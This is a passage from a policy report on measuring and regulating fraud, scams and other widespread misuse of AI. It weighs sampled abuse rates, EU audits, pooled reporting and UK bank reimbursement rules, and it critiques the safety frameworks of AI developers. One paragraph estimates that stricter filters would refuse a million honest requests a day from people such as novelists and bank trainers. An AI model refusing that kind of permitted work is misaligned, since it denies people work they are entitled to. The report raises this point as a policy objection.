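A stricter version would have developers publish the share of sampled conversations that break the rules on fraud or deception, and the share of scam accounts planted and run by outside testers that the developer finds within a month. A developer that missed more than half of the planted accounts for two quarters in a row, for example, would have to improve its detection before releasing its next model.

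Estimating the first number requires very large samples. Anthropic's check of election abuse found about five violations in 250,000 conversations. To measure a rate that low to within about 20 per cent, a company would need roughly 100 violations, which means checking about 5 million conversations. Software could scan most of them, but many users would object to having their conversations searched for this purpose.

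The sampled rate would also be easy to misuse. A company that looks harder finds more abuse, so a trigger based on the amount detected would penalise companies for investigating thoroughly. The planted accounts would avoid this problem, but they would cover only the kinds of scam the testers thought of, and a company might learn to recognise the testers.

Some abuse is common enough for a small sample to reveal it. In the Grok case, by the campaign group's estimate, about 65 per cent of the images were sexualised. X's staff could have found the problem by looking at a hundred images on the first day.

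### A yearly assessment with an outside audit

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something like this of the largest online services. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates and reduce them. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the rules for online advertising, explains that an independent auditor must also check the service every year, and that the company must act on the auditor's recommendations if the result is not positive. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and users' health, and no single incident has to reach a minimum size.

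These duties now extend to an AI developer. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the classification rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search, but they argue that ordinary chat could still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, a scammer's request for a script may fall outside the assessment. Even if they agree, the listed risks fit election disinformation better than a private message asking for money.

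The Act could also let outsiders see more of what happens on ChatGPT. Researchers vetted by regulators can request data to study systemic risks and to check whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

The main objection is that the existing assessments and audits have been weak. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audit reports, which 19 companies published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's assessment of systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating the company. For YouTube, EY seems to have checked that Google followed a procedure, without forming its own view of the risks. Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had tested the services on a large scale.

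The companies' own assessments have similar problems. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) summarises a review which found that reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X had improved somewhat since 2023, but often described risks vaguely and offered no evidence that safeguards worked. According to Lawfare, the reports also lack a clear definition of systemic risk.

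X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was stricter than the other auditors and reported in 2024 that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" risk assessments. X still launched Grok's one-click image tool a year later. The Act did not prevent the tool's abuse, but it gave the Commission a legal basis for opening proceedings within a month.

### Pooling reports across developers

No single AI company can see how much fraud involves AI, because scammers often use several services. British banks faced a similar problem, and UK Finance now combines their losses into national figures. AI developers could send regular reports of confirmed abuse to a shared body, including the type of harm, the method and the accounts involved.

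The body would have to match accounts across companies, because if three developers each banned the same gang, a simple total would count three gangs. Matching payment details in coded form would reduce this double counting without giving every company a list of its rivals' customers.

Pooled reports would be most useful for spotting a method that criminals are copying. One developer might see four people using a new trick to get past a bank's identity check and treat it as a minor problem. If ten developers each reported four cases in the same week, the bank would have a reason to change the check immediately.

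Privacy is the hardest problem. If developers share only confirmed cases, they protect most innocent customers but lose the weak clues that become convincing only in combination. If they also share suspicions, an honest user whom one company flags by mistake could have trouble with all of them. A pooled total would also miss any abuse that developers don't catch and all abuse of open-weight models.

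### Making payment firms repay victims

Britain has taken a different approach to scams by putting the duty on the firms that move the money. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim for authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half, so a firm that lets criminals open accounts now bears part of the cost.

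The regulator commissioned an outside review, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The value of these scams was about 21 per cent, or £73 million, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so measured benefits exceeded costs by £17 million to £29 million.

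The rule applied to the whole industry at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group of banks for comparison. Other causes may therefore explain part of the fall. But losses fell most at the firms that had had the highest fraud rates, and the firms said the rule was an important reason for their stronger controls. Both findings suggest the rule made a difference.

More recently, however, losses to authorised push payment scams rose by 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures may differ from the review's partly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which can be long after the victim paid, while the review counted scams by the date they happened. UK Finance's figures also include scams that the reimbursement rule doesn't cover. Even so, the review covered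 only one year, and the rule's effect may be fading as criminals adapt.

Some criminals may already have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. The share of losses that victims get back also ranges from 21 to 94 per cent depending on the firm, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap.

Reimbursement has a large practical advantage over the other options, because nobody has to prove that a scammer used AI. Rescorla recommends a similar approach for telephone fraud, with wider checks that a caller's number is genuine and clearer warnings when it isn't. These checks would help less when a caller claims to be a relative using a borrowed phone.

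Reimbursement by banks can make up for stolen money but not for a damaged reputation or a manipulated election. Banks also object to paying for scams that start elsewhere, and UK Finance wants stronger duties on technology and telecoms companies. The Payment Systems Regulator has also called for a "step-change" from those companies. At the end of 2026 it plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims, and this could help show where new duties would do the most good.

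### What each option would have caught

The table applies the six options to three documented cases and to ordinary scams by unrelated criminals. An option "catches" a case if it would have required someone to act in time to reduce the harm. The table's entries are judgements, since most of the options exist only in part.

| Option | Grok's sexualised images | The network of AI dating apps | Ordinary scams by unrelated criminals | The Russian operation in Latin America |
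|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a year's losses | No; the harm was not financial | No; too small alone | Possibly, but a year late | No |
| Lower capability levels | Only with a level for sexual images | Probably; the model replaced hundreds of workers | Partly; the developer would have to show that its safeguards work | Unlikely; AI played a small part |
| Measurement after release | Yes, within a day or two | Possibly; single chats looked like role-play | Partly | Unlikely |
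| Yearly assessment and audit | No, although X was already under this duty | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely; it covers general risks to elections, not particular operations |
| Pooled reports | Little help; one company made the images | Probably; the studio used several developers' models | Partly; best for copied methods | Possibly, if other companies held clues |
| Duties on payment firms | No | Probably not; users paid for a chat service | Yes, for many bank transfers | No |

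The Russian operation is the hardest to catch with any of these options because so little of it seems to have involved AI. Even a developer that perfectly measured the abuse of its own model would have seen only a small part of the operation.

### The case for leaving the division as it is

One argument for keeping frameworks narrow is that they lose force when they try to cover everything. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks offers some support for this. Cohere's framework extends well beyond catastrophic risks to child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and NVIDIA's includes persuasion and large-scale discrimination. METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release in either framework.

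Two companies are too few to show that breadth caused the weakness. Naver's framework covers only loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, yet it also lacks capability thresholds. Google's includes manipulation and still has both thresholds and conditions for halting a release. The concern about breadth is more convincing when applied to staff time, since people who investigate romance scams have less time to test for biological weapons. A company could reduce that conflict by giving fraud a separate team and budget and putting it in its own lower tier.

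Political speech raises a more basic problem. To estimate how much disinformation its model adds, a company would have to decide which claims are false and which changes of opinion are harmful. Governments and political parties would try to influence those decisions.

Developers could avoid many of these disputes by counting deceptive conduct instead of false opinions. An invented expert or a network of fake accounts is deceptive whatever political views it promotes, and Anthropic's Usage Policy already defines much of this conduct. Investigators would still face difficult cases, such as a real organisation that hides who funds it. These difficulties are not a reason to leave scams out of a framework.

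Stricter filters would also block legitimate users. If a filter wrongly stopped one honest request in a thousand, a service with a billion requests a day would refuse a million of them. The people affected would include novelists, fundraisers, and bank staff writing examples of scams to train their colleagues.

This is a strong objection to filtering individual requests more aggressively, but none of the six options requires it. Developers can look for patterns across accounts, and banks can delay a suspicious payment. British banks' stronger controls seem to have made some payments slower or harder, but Frontier Economics found limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses.

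Open-weight models are a problem for every option that relies on developers, because abusers can switch to them. Rescorla describes a similar pattern after Mr. Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in 2025. Some research indicates that total activity did not fall, because users moved to other sites.

But Rescorla also expects that effective rules on mainstream services would make sexual deepfakes harder to produce and could greatly reduce their number. Professional fraud gangs are more determined than most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images, so rules for developers will probably do less to stop them.

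Rules written before anyone knows what works may also entrench measures that don't help, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma." It is less severe for measurement than for the other options, because a year of published abuse rates would be useful even if regulators then did nothing more.

### Would companies act on a wider framework?

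Adding fraud to a framework would change little if the framework did not constrain the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness.

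Several of the gaps would matter a great deal for aggregate harm. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. If a company added fraud to a framework with these gaps and promised to respond "as appropriate", outsiders could not tell what it had agreed to do or whether it had done it.

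Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and the scoring involved judgement. They assessed frameworks from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs. A framework with a low score can still affect a release, as OpenAI's did when Astra reached a cyber threshold that the company had described in some detail.

Manipulation is the opposite case, because OpenAI lists the risk without setting tiers for it. The European Code of Practice calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk and, according to METR's comparison, lets developers base them partly on "risk estimates". A developer could therefore already write a tier for manipulation based partly on the expected amount of harm.

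California law gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to catch 60 per cent of planted scam accounts within a month and caught almost none, it would clearly have broken its promise. It would be much harder to fine if it had promised only "appropriate" measures against fraud.
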